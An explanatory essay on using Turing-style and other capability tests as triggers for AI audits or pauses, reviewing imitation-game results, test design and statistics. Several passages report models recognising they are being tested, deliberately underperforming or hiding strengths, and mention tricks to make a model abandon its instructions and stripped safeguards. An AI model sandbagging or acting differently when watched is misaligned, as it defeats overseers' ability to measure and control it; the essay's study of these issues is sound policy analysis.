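# Turing-style and other capability tests as triggers for AI governance

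## What a test-based trigger is

A test-based trigger is a rule that requires a set response, such as an audit, a restriction or a pause in development, when an artificial intelligence system reaches a set result on a test. Whoever adopts the rule chooses the response in advance, usually before any system exists that could trigger it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes similar rules that governments and companies already use. The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds at which they would consider severe risks from a model intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Other proposals draw on the older Turing test, in which human judges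 try to tell a machine from a person by its conversation.

A law could require a developer to submit to an independent audit once its machine has passed for human in a two-hour interview. The test in this example is modelled on a real bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each candidate, so a single trial involves 24 hours of interviews. Each judge then declares every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer passes if it fools at least two of the three judges and its median rank also equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

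A trigger has four parts: a measure, a threshold, a response and a decider. The measure is what someone observes or counts, here the judges' verdicts and rankings. The threshold is the value or finding at which the response falls due. The words "passes for human" do not set one. The wager rules show how much detail a legislature might have to add: under them, a machine could fool two judges and still fail because it ranked below the people. The response is the audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define this as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They distinguish four levels of assurance and think the upper two are not yet feasible, so a law that required only "an audit" would leave the response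 about as vague as "passes for human" leaves the threshold. The decider is whoever has the authority to find that a system has crossed the threshold. In the wager the judges vote, but a committee of three picks the judges and writes the detailed procedure. The two bettors sit on the committee and choose its third member.

Changing one part of a trigger makes it a different trigger. Kurzweil and Kapor attached only a charitable donation to their test; a ban attached to the same test would give everyone involved much stronger reasons to fight over the result. Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 show why it matters who decides. The AI developer Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With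 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a summary of reporting by Politico. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would determine whether the conditions were met, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could order the halt. In California, the governor's administration has recommended that licensed private verifiers do the testing and that state officials have the power to halt a model at once, with judicial review afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on an Anadolu Agency report.

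Some published policies lack part of a trigger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve companies' safety policies in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that METR found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Much of the content of such policies consists of if-then commitments, promises that stated safeguards will be in place if a model shows a stated capability.

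### Turing's imitation game

The two-hour interview derives from a parlour game. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a man, a woman and an interrogator who sits in a separate room and puts typed questions to both. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. This version compares two error rates and has no fixed pass mark. The figure that people often take for a pass mark comes from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. As Kurzweil points out, Turing did not specify how long the interview should last or how expert the judges should be. Anyone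 who turns the game into a rule has to decide both.

Turing meant the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did not propose the game as a measure of danger. He did discuss the worry that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, under the heading "Heads in the Sand", and said it called for consolation more than refutation.

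Two features of the game matter more for a trigger than they did for Turing's purpose. First, a machine that thinks can still lose. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and that such a machine could fail. He called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine won. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing treated doing well in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. A failed test therefore does not give a regulator proof that a system is weak. Second, a good player hides its strengths. In Turing's sample dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing says later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would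 make mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. So the transcript of a pass may understate what the machine can do.

Researchers later linked the Turing test to policy. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that such systems urgently need regulation, with more transparency and oversight. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) recommends using a well-designed version of the test to guide policy and legal decisions, such as whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) has since reported passes in a controlled version of the test, but not everyone thinks the test is suited to these uses. At a London meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, reported in Communications of the ACM, the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon said that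 a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

### Judges, competitors and assisted users

In a Turing-style test a person judges the machine, so the result depends on both. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the same London meeting that "it's incredibly easy to fool people". A pass may mean that the machine is very good or that the judges were careless, which is why some designs use adversarial judges, who know how such systems work and try hard to expose them.

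People can also take part as competitors. Experimenters give the same tasks to people and to a model and score both, and the people's result becomes the human baseline. The model doesn't have to pass as human, unlike in Kurzweil's test, where the three people compete with the computer only at seeming human. The baseline depends on which people the experimenters recruit, since a model may beat students and lose to specialists on the same questions. Comparison with experts is useful for thinking about risk because a model, unlike an expert, can run in many copies for many users. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) chooses which capabilities should count as warning signs mostly by asking what would follow if a model matched some type of human expert and could then be copied in this way.

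An uplift study compares how well people do a task with a model and without it, and the difference is the uplift. Karnofsky's most demanding example is a test in which an amateur, guided by a model from start to finish, attempts a harmless task as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon. The result again depends on the comparison chosen. An early Anthropic policy that Karnofsky quotes measures added risk against what people can already get from search engines and textbooks, and a model will look less dangerous against that baseline than against no help at all.

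A model can get different results depending on how it is compared with humans. It could fool most judges and do worse than specialists at laboratory planning, yet still help a novice a great deal because the novice started with so little knowledge. A model could also match the specialists but barely help a novice who can't follow its advice. Legislators who use "human-level" in a law would have to specify which comparison they mean.

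### From score to harm

None of these results is itself a harm. A legislature that uses a test to trigger an audit relies on three inferences, any of which can be wrong: that the score reflects an underlying capability, that the capability gives someone (or the system itself) an opportunity to cause harm, and that harm then follows.

A test score can overstate or understate a model's capability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) identifies the problems of saturation, where the leading models all score near the top, contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data, and strategically designed evaluations. A system approved on the basis of such a test may have quite different capabilities from those its score implies. Scores can also be too low, because testers who write poor prompts or withhold useful tools will see less than the model can do. Elicitation, the work of bringing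 out a model's best performance, has no clear point at which it is finished, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns that proving the absence of a capability is difficult. A newer concern is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour there proved little. Capability scores are open to the same doubt if a model can deliberately underperform.

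Whether a capability creates an opportunity for harm depends on the model's safeguards and on the means of the people who might want to get round them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, approaches this through threat modelling, in which analysts trace plausible routes from a capability to a harm and ask what a given kind of attacker could do with the model. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen is of little use to a terrorist if it reliably refuses, but very useful if users can persuade it to answer or if a thief copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Brundage and colleagues note that harm can also arise from systems that the developer never deploys to outsiders. For the invented law, much depends on which harm its drafters had in mind. A machine that passes for human over two hours would clearly be useful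 to a fraudster, but its bearing on pathogens is much less clear.

An opportunity to cause harm does not always lead to harm, because other people react. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that makes large-scale fraud easy. Early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, some of it using the same kind of AI, before the losses grew very large. An earlier Anthropic policy, excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed that stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary for some capabilities if defenders could use similar capabilities. This is a reason not to fix a threshold permanently, and the Google DeepMind paper expects developers to keep revising their thresholds as society adapts.

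Rule-makers can choose where on the chain to put the threshold, and either end has drawbacks. Other industries often put it on the risk of harm itself. American aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds for AI in principle, but in 2024 they judged that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. They place training compute at the other end of the chain. It is easy to measure early in development but is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities fall between the two, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds. The Anthropic bill puts its threshold at the harm end of the chain. Its evaluators would have to judge whether a model threatened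 50 people, which no test score measures directly.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires but there is no danger, and a miss occurs when there is danger but the trigger doesn't fire. Under the invented law, an agreeable chatbot with no other abilities could cause a false alarm. A system that excels at breaking into computers but talks like a machine would cause a miss.

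Some made-up numbers show how missed models and false alarms trade off. Suppose that developers release 200 harmless models and 4 dangerous ones, and that a test flags 3 of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones. The trigger fires 23 times, with 20 false alarms and one miss. Let C be the loss from responding to a harmless model, and L the net loss averted by responding to a dangerous one. The trigger is worth having if 3L is greater than 20C, which means L must be more than about seven times C. Suppose that a lower threshold catches the fourth dangerous model but flags 60 harmless ones in total. The change adds 40 false alarms, so it is worth making only if L is more than 40 times C. An audit might well meet that condition, but a long halt to development has a far higher C, so the same threshold could be sensible for an audit and indefensible for a halt.

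A test's usefulness also depends on its difficulty. Karnofsky observes that a model that does badly on easy tests is probably far from dangerous, but doing well on them is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

This is the main argument for a staged series, in which each harder test has its own consequence. Passing the two-hour interview might lead to an audit, passing a longer one with expert adversarial judges might lead to limits on release, and passing a still harder test might lead to a pause. False alarms at the first stage do little harm because they lead only to an audit. *Training Compute Thresholds* applies a similar logic to other measures, using compute as a first filter and capability thresholds for the models it picks out.

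"Staged" can also mean organised as an event under fixed rules. Kurzweil's wager provides for staged tests, and the Loebner Prize was an annual staged test before expert judges. It ran from 1990 to 2020 and no system passed, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). A staged test produces a public result that is hard to dispute, but the result covers one version of a system on one day. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

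### Four views

Some people would measure AI systems against humans. Others would set thresholds on specific dangerous capabilities, or use general measures such as training compute or perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Still others would act before any system passes a test. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) takes this position. These groups disagree about whether scores predict harm, whether a score stays trustworthy once a rule depends on it, and who should decide that a system has crossed the threshold and then act.

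## How Turing-style tests are run and what they have shown

Turing-style tests have no agreed rules, so a law that referred only to "the Turing test" could mean an easy test or a nearly impossible one. The difficulty depends on who judges, how long they talk and how many of them the machine has to fool. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes two versions in *Types and Degrees of Turing Indistinguishability; Thinking and Consciousness* (2025). In his low-bar test, ordinary users chat for about five minutes, and the machine passes if perhaps 20 per cent of them guess wrong. In his high-bar test, the judges are experts at telling humans from machines, the conversation lasts an hour or more, and the machine fails if even 55 per cent of the judges guess correctly. Schwitzgebel wrote in June 2025 that the best language models already passed the low-bar test, and that it would be a long time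 before any passed the high-bar one, if any ever did.

### What makes a test easy or hard

In a two-party test, each judge talks to one candidate and says whether it is a person or a machine. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must pick out the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives two reasons why the three-party version should be harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, rather than only with a general idea of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human, and so can't default to calling every candidate human.

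The human candidates affect the test's difficulty too. A machine can easily beat a person who gives bored one-word answers. In Turing's game, both candidates try to win, and some later designs call for people who also know how AI systems fail and can avoid sounding like them. People may try harder for a prize than for course credit, but Jones and Bergen leave the effect of incentives to future work.

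How close a machine comes to passing depends on the pass rule. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier two-party test, run online with members of the public. Judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt for human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. GPT-4 therefore fell 0.3 percentage points short of fooling half its judges and about 16 points short of doing as well as people.

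### Five minutes with a stranger

The best-known pass comes from Jones and Bergen's later three-party experiments. They released the first results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and the 2026 paper, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, adds a longer replication. For the original experiments, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human candidate. The judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen added a short delay to each AI reply, based on its length, so that speed would not give the AI away. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight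 messages over 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play someone young, introverted, familiar with internet culture and inclined to use slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If judges could not tell that ELIZA was a machine, a good result for a modern model would mean little.

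The table shows how often judges chose the machine over the person. A rate of 50 per cent is what guessing would produce.

| AI system and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
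| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

How many of these systems passed depends on the rule. Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a system passes if judges do no better than chance at finding the person, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did so with the persona prompt in both groups. Turing's forecast was less demanding, since he expected judges to be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 meets that standard even with the minimal prompt, because its judges were right in 64 per cent of games. Schwitzgebel's low bar of 20 per cent is lower still, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, clears it on the combined five-minute figures, so a law that used this threshold could require an audit of ELIZA.

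The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36 to 73 per cent. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so the higher score shows what GPT-4.5 could do after some effort to find a good prompt. In UC San Diego's press release on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. A regulator would still have to worry about fraud, because a fraudster can write the prompt, which Jones says in the same release is relatively easy. A trigger based on what people could do with a model would have to use the persona result, or a better one if testers found a better prompt.

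The choice of judges also made a large difference. With the same persona, LLaMa won 45 per cent of its games when undergraduates were the judges and 65 per cent when Prolific participants were. The students may have done better because they shared a campus with the human candidates and could ask about local lunch spots or the latest slang. If a legal test let developers choose the judges, a developer could shift the result by 20 percentage points without changing the model.

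It is less clear whether experts would do much better than the public. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting the AI. In the 2026 paper neither factor had a consistent effect. But these participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may have no practice at exposing one. The judges could probably have done better, since they made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model abandon its instructions, though few tried either. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether those methods work or whether skilful judges were just more likely to use them.

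Many judges were looking for personality and style, which helps explain ELIZA's score. Some judged it human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. Judges who picked a candidate as human because it lacked some piece of knowledge tended to be right. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a candidate fits the judge's idea of a human. That idea changes as people get used to chatbots, so an unchanged model could pass one year and fail the next because judges had learned its habits.

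The 15-minute replication addressed the objection that five minutes is too short. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people through Prolific, who played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages per conversation. GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed with the persona prompt. This is good evidence that the earlier result didn't depend on rushed judges, but it doesn't show that time makes no difference. Against Prolific judges, LLaMa's rate fell from 65 per cent at five minutes to 56 per cent at 15, which could be chance or the start of a decline. The researchers couldn't retest GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so they used GPT-5 instead. A regulator trying to recheck a disputed pass could face the same problem.

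### Captions, colours and eye movements

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran a larger study that went beyond conversation, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. Most of these tests were much simpler than Jones and Bergen's games. The judge looked at a finished response, such as a caption or a conversation between two other parties, and said whether it came from a person or a machine.

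The September 2025 manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results by task. The last column averages the two success rates, so 50 per cent means judges could not tell people and machines apart, and 100 per cent means they always could.

| Task | Human responses judges identified correctly | AI responses judges identified correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
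| Giving a word associated with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour in an image | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Listing objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Judges did only slightly better than chance on every task. This is less impressive for the two shortest tasks, which give a judge little to go on. A single word, such as "night" in response to "day", could come from a person or a machine. The eye-movement result is weaker still, because most judges probably could not read such patterns at all. They did no better than guessing when the researchers showed them eye movements recorded on a different image from the one displayed, though they did notice absurd patterns, such as an eye fixed on a single random spot.

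The conversation result changed when judges could ask the questions. Zhang and colleagues built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for between one and 20 exchanges. The judges identified both correctly every time, even when the researchers told the human candidates to imitate a machine. In the earlier task, the judges had read conversations on set topics between parties who weren't trying to expose each other. In the app they could ask about family, politics or technical chemistry, and GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed that it was the machine by declining to answer because it was an AI.

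That last weakness came from the model's safety training, so the researchers repeated the live test with LLAMA-3-70B, an openly available model, after disabling its safeguards. Over 188 trials, the 28 human judges no longer detected the model every time, though they did better as conversations grew longer. A model may therefore fail a Turing-style test because its developer trained it to be honest about what it is. Anyone can remove that training from an openly available model, so such a failure gives little reassurance about what the model could do once someone else has modified it.

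Zhang and colleagues also have better evidence on expertise than the surveys in Jones and Bergen's experiments. They gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised AI responses more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. A short round of practice with feedback produced no statistically significant improvement. Expert judges therefore probably make a test harder for an AI to pass, but a brief training session may not be enough to give other judges the same skill.

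Software was often a better judge than people. A simple program trained on human and AI captions correctly identified 72 per cent of the human ones and 83 per cent of the AI ones without seeing the images. Some of this advantage came from seeing more examples. When the researchers gave the program only as many examples as the human judges had received in the feedback sessions, people did better on captions and about as well on conversations. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest system for human judges to detect in conversation and the easiest for the program. Schwitzgebel points out that a machine might fool unaided judges but fail once they can use detection tools, and Blenderbot is close to a real example of this. Anyone writing a rule would need to decide whether judges may use such tools. They might be excluded from a trigger aimed at scams, because most victims don't have them.

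### The harder protocols

None of these experiments comes near Schwitzgebel's high bar. Several people have written rules for tests that would come closer.

The two-hour interviews in Kurzweil and Kapor's wager make it demanding, but the computer has to fool only two of three judges. If judges recognised real people only 66 per cent of the time, as in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, the chance that at least two of three would call a given person human would be 3 × 0.66² × 0.34 + 0.66³, or about 73 per cent. A real person would fail that part of the test more than a quarter of the time. Good judges with two hours should do better than members of the public with a few minutes, but three verdicts are still a weak basis for a legal decision.

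The forecasting site Metaculus, where people predict events under written rules, has hosted a question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The rules work as follows:

1. The organisers recruit judges and human candidates who all have an expert understanding of current AI systems and the ways they fail.
2. The AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. Any medium will do, provided that it allows ordinary language.
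3. The judges do their best to expose the AI and the human candidates do their best to prove that they are human. All of them know that they fail if the AI passes.
4. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human candidates.
5. The site's administrators decide whether a credible published report describes a well-designed test that meets these conditions, and try to exclude tests marred by cheating or conflicts of interest.

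The conditions are strict, but the pass rule is generous. The AI fails only if more than half of the judges rank it as less human than all five human candidates. Judges who guessed at random would rank it last one time in six. The wording also leaves unclear whether each judge gets two hours. If ten judges took turns within a single two-hour session, each would have 12 minutes, less than in Jones and Bergen's replication.

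One research group argued that earlier studies claiming a pass had not followed Turing's instructions closely enough. It ran a three-player imitation game with GPT-4-Turbo that followed them as closely as possible, using established scientific standards where Turing had been vague, and GPT-4-Turbo did not pass. Jones and Bergen report that judges in three-party tests of older language models picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Newer models explain at most part of the large gap between that result and GPT-4.5's. GPT-4o, with the minimal prompt, won just 21 per cent of its games in Jones and Bergen's experiment, so a good persona may matter as much as a better model.

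Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives up on imitation and tests work instead. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and writes about AI, calls his proposal the Turing-AGI Test, after artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The judge designs several days of work for a candidate, who may be an AI or a skilled professional. The candidate gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom, but learns nothing about the task in advance. A judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback as it goes. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. (Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, has proposed a related test of whether an AI can make money.)

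Ng complains that the Loebner Prize rewarded programs for faking typing errors, and that developers end up tuning their models to any set of questions fixed in advance. A surprise task avoids both problems, and the result would be much better evidence than a chat of whether an AI can do a job. But Ng wants the test to deflate exaggerated claims about AI, and he leaves out much of what a legal trigger would need, including the number of judges and tasks, who scores the work, and how close to the professional's performance counts as equal. One judge might choose call-centre work and another a week of legal research, and the same AI could pass the first and fail the second.

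Researchers appear to have run only one of these four, the GPT-4-Turbo game. The deadline for the wager is the end of 2029. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed tests lasting an hour or more, expert judges and paid incentives as future work. Current models are a good deal stronger than those in the published experiments and might pass a two-hour adversarial test, but no published result shows whether they would.

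### How chance can decide a pass

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose a law requires an audit if at least 50 of 100 judges, each in a separate three-party game, take the machine for the human. Suppose also that the machine would fool 45 per cent of such judges over a very large number of games. At this true rate, it is slightly worse than a real person at seeming human, so ideally it would fail the test.

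The number of judges fooled varies between runs, averaging 45 with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5. A score of 50 is therefore only one standard deviation above the average, and the machine has about an 18 per cent chance of passing, found by adding the binomial probabilities of every score from 50 to 100. If a developer makes five independent attempts, a machine that should fail has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.82⁵) of passing at least once.

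A developer might want that pass for publicity, but one facing an audit would want the machine to fail, which can also happen by chance. A machine with a true rate of 55 per cent should trigger the audit, but it has about a 13 per cent chance of scoring below 50. If the law let the developer run the test five times and accepted any one failure as clearance, the machine would avoid the audit about half the time.

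The remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and count them all. If the law pooled the five attempts into one test with 500 judges and a pass mark of 250, the machine with the 45 per cent rate would pass only between 1 and 2 per cent of the time. But a machine that is exactly as convincing as a person has a true rate of 50 per cent, right on the pass mark, so it would fail nearly half the time however many judges there were.

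Researchers often use a different rule, under which a machine passes if its score is not significantly below 50 per cent. This means that any shortfall could easily have arisen by chance if judges were only guessing, so a pass does not rule out a real gap. In Jones and Bergen's undergraduate group, LLaMa with its persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45 per cent, which counted as a pass. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the machine might do slightly better than people, or judges might be able to spot it nearly two times in three.

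This rule also makes small tests easier to pass. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of 76 games against Prolific judges, or 42 per cent, which was not significantly different from 50 per cent. The same percentage over ten times as many games would have been. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that it is hard to confirm that there is no difference. Including ELIZA helps, because judges who spotted it were not guessing throughout. But judges who spot ELIZA can still miss a subtler difference, or there may be too few games to reveal it.

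GPT-4.5's 73 per cent with the persona prompt is stronger evidence, because it is well above 50 in both groups and so doesn't rest on a failure to find a difference. However, judges were still telling the two candidates apart. They usually mistook the model for the human, so reversing their verdicts would have made them right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but they prefer to call it a pass, since some real people also seem more human than others. A law should settle in advance whether such a result is a pass, and a threshold of "at least 50 per cent" does so.

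To show that a machine is about as convincing as a person, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. The law might set this margin at five percentage points and require the whole confidence interval to fall between 45 and 55 per cent. It takes about 385 games to make the interval that narrow, and even then the machine would have to score almost exactly 50 per cent, so a practical test would need many more. The effect of running too few games depends on the rule. If a machine passes whenever testers fail to find a difference, small tests will trigger audits of machines that judges could in fact detect. If testers must instead show that any difference is slight, a small test will never trigger an audit, which gives a developer who wants to avoid one a reason to keep the test small.

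## The case for comparison with humans as a trigger

A well-run Turing-style test can show how human a machine seems. Anyone who wants to use it as a trigger also has to explain why that result, or any other comparison with people, should create a legal duty. The strongest case has four premises:

1. Voters and legislators can understand a comparison with people without technical training.
2. A test of general ability may catch dangers that nobody thought to list.
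3. Many institutions assume that only people can do certain things, so they need warning when machines can do them too.
4. Once a government has published the rules of a test, neither it nor a developer can easily redefine a pass.

A legislature that accepted all four premises would have a reason to act when a system passed the test, even if nobody could yet say what harm it might do. But some of the premises are much stronger than others, and they support different duties.

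### A result that people can understand

Legislators know roughly what it means for an AI system to do a paralegal's job as well as a paralegal, but few of them have even a rough idea of what 10^25 floating-point operations means.

However, earlier passes were just as easy to understand and changed little. Pantsar (2025) observes in *Intelligence is not deception* that reports of programs passing the Turing test have had relatively little effect. After the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines, many researchers wanted to replace the test with a new series of tests, according to Nautilus. At a 2025 Cambridge conference, Google's James Manyika declared, "We've passed the Turing test, now what?", as King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* reports.

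Supporters can reply that no rule required anyone to act on those passes, and that a trigger would. This is fair, but a legislature has to care about a test before it will write it into law, and the passes so far don't seem to have persuaded many legislators that the tests matter.

People may also misunderstand a result that sounds simple. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. A voter might picture an average adult when the testers had used specialists. If the law names the comparison group, such as accountants with five years' experience, the result is a little harder to explain, but still much easier to explain than a count of operations.

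### Dangers that nobody listed

A list of dangerous capabilities can include only those its writers have thought of, while a judge in an open conversation can ask about anything. A machine that matched educated adults at every mental task would also match them at harmful tasks that nobody had listed.

However, a machine may become dangerous long before it matches people at everything. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) names several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after artificial general intelligence. One could engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and another could run a sophisticated cyber campaign against a power grid. Either might still be worse than most adults at remembering a conversation from the day before. Most educated adults can't engineer such a pathogen, so a machine's general similarity to them is little evidence of whether it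 can.

A general test also covers less than its name suggests. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the same test results can fit several descriptions of an ability. A model that answers every legal question on a test may be good at legal reasoning, or only at questions that come with the relevant text. Both descriptions fit the test results, but they predict different performance when a lawyer needs the model to find current law and cite it. In a real example Reynolds gives, vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries.

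The best reply is to use a general test alongside a list of dangerous capabilities. The test would then be worth having if it caught even a few systems that the list missed. This is a good reason to add a human-comparison test to other triggers, but it gives little support for relying on one alone.

### Institutions that take people for granted

When a government department asks the public about a new road, it assumes that 10,000 different letters came from about 10,000 people. A campaign that can generate the letters by machine makes the count nearly worthless, even though no single letter is harmful. Teachers who set essays and bank staff who talk to customers make similar assumptions.

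In these cases, what matters is whether the people on the receiving end can tell an AI from a human, and a Turing-style test measures that directly. A regulator doesn't have to infer a hidden ability from the score and then work out how someone might misuse it. This premise is therefore the strongest of the four.

One objection is that institutions become vulnerable at different times. A school has a problem as soon as a model can write a passable essay, even if the model is poor at conversation. A bank that questions its customers at length may be safe for longer. A single test would trigger too late for some institutions and too early for others, so regulators would need to match the test to the institution.

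The premise also supports only some responses. If a machine can pass for human in a short chat, a government has good reason to require AI systems to identify themselves and to help institutions find better ways to check that they are dealing with a person. It has much less reason to pause development, because the model that passed would still exist and institutions still couldn't assume that anything that chats like a person is one.

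### Rules that stay fixed

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, keep shifting as machines master each task that people once thought required human intellect. A published protocol should prevent this, but its writers must make many choices, and each can change the result. Their proposed AGI score is a good test case because Hendrycks and colleagues tried to base it on research that had nothing to do with AI.

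*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It bases its scoring on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on test results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without using the psychologists' work.

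The score covers ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. Testers divide the points in each domain among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and one each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 earned seven of these ten points, losing two for induction and one for adaptation.

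Reynolds (2025) suggests a different set of weights in *From Checklists to Clusters* because he thinks some abilities are more central to intelligence than others. The table shows the published scores beside his sample weights.

| Domain | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) | Sample weight from Reynolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
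| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **100%** |

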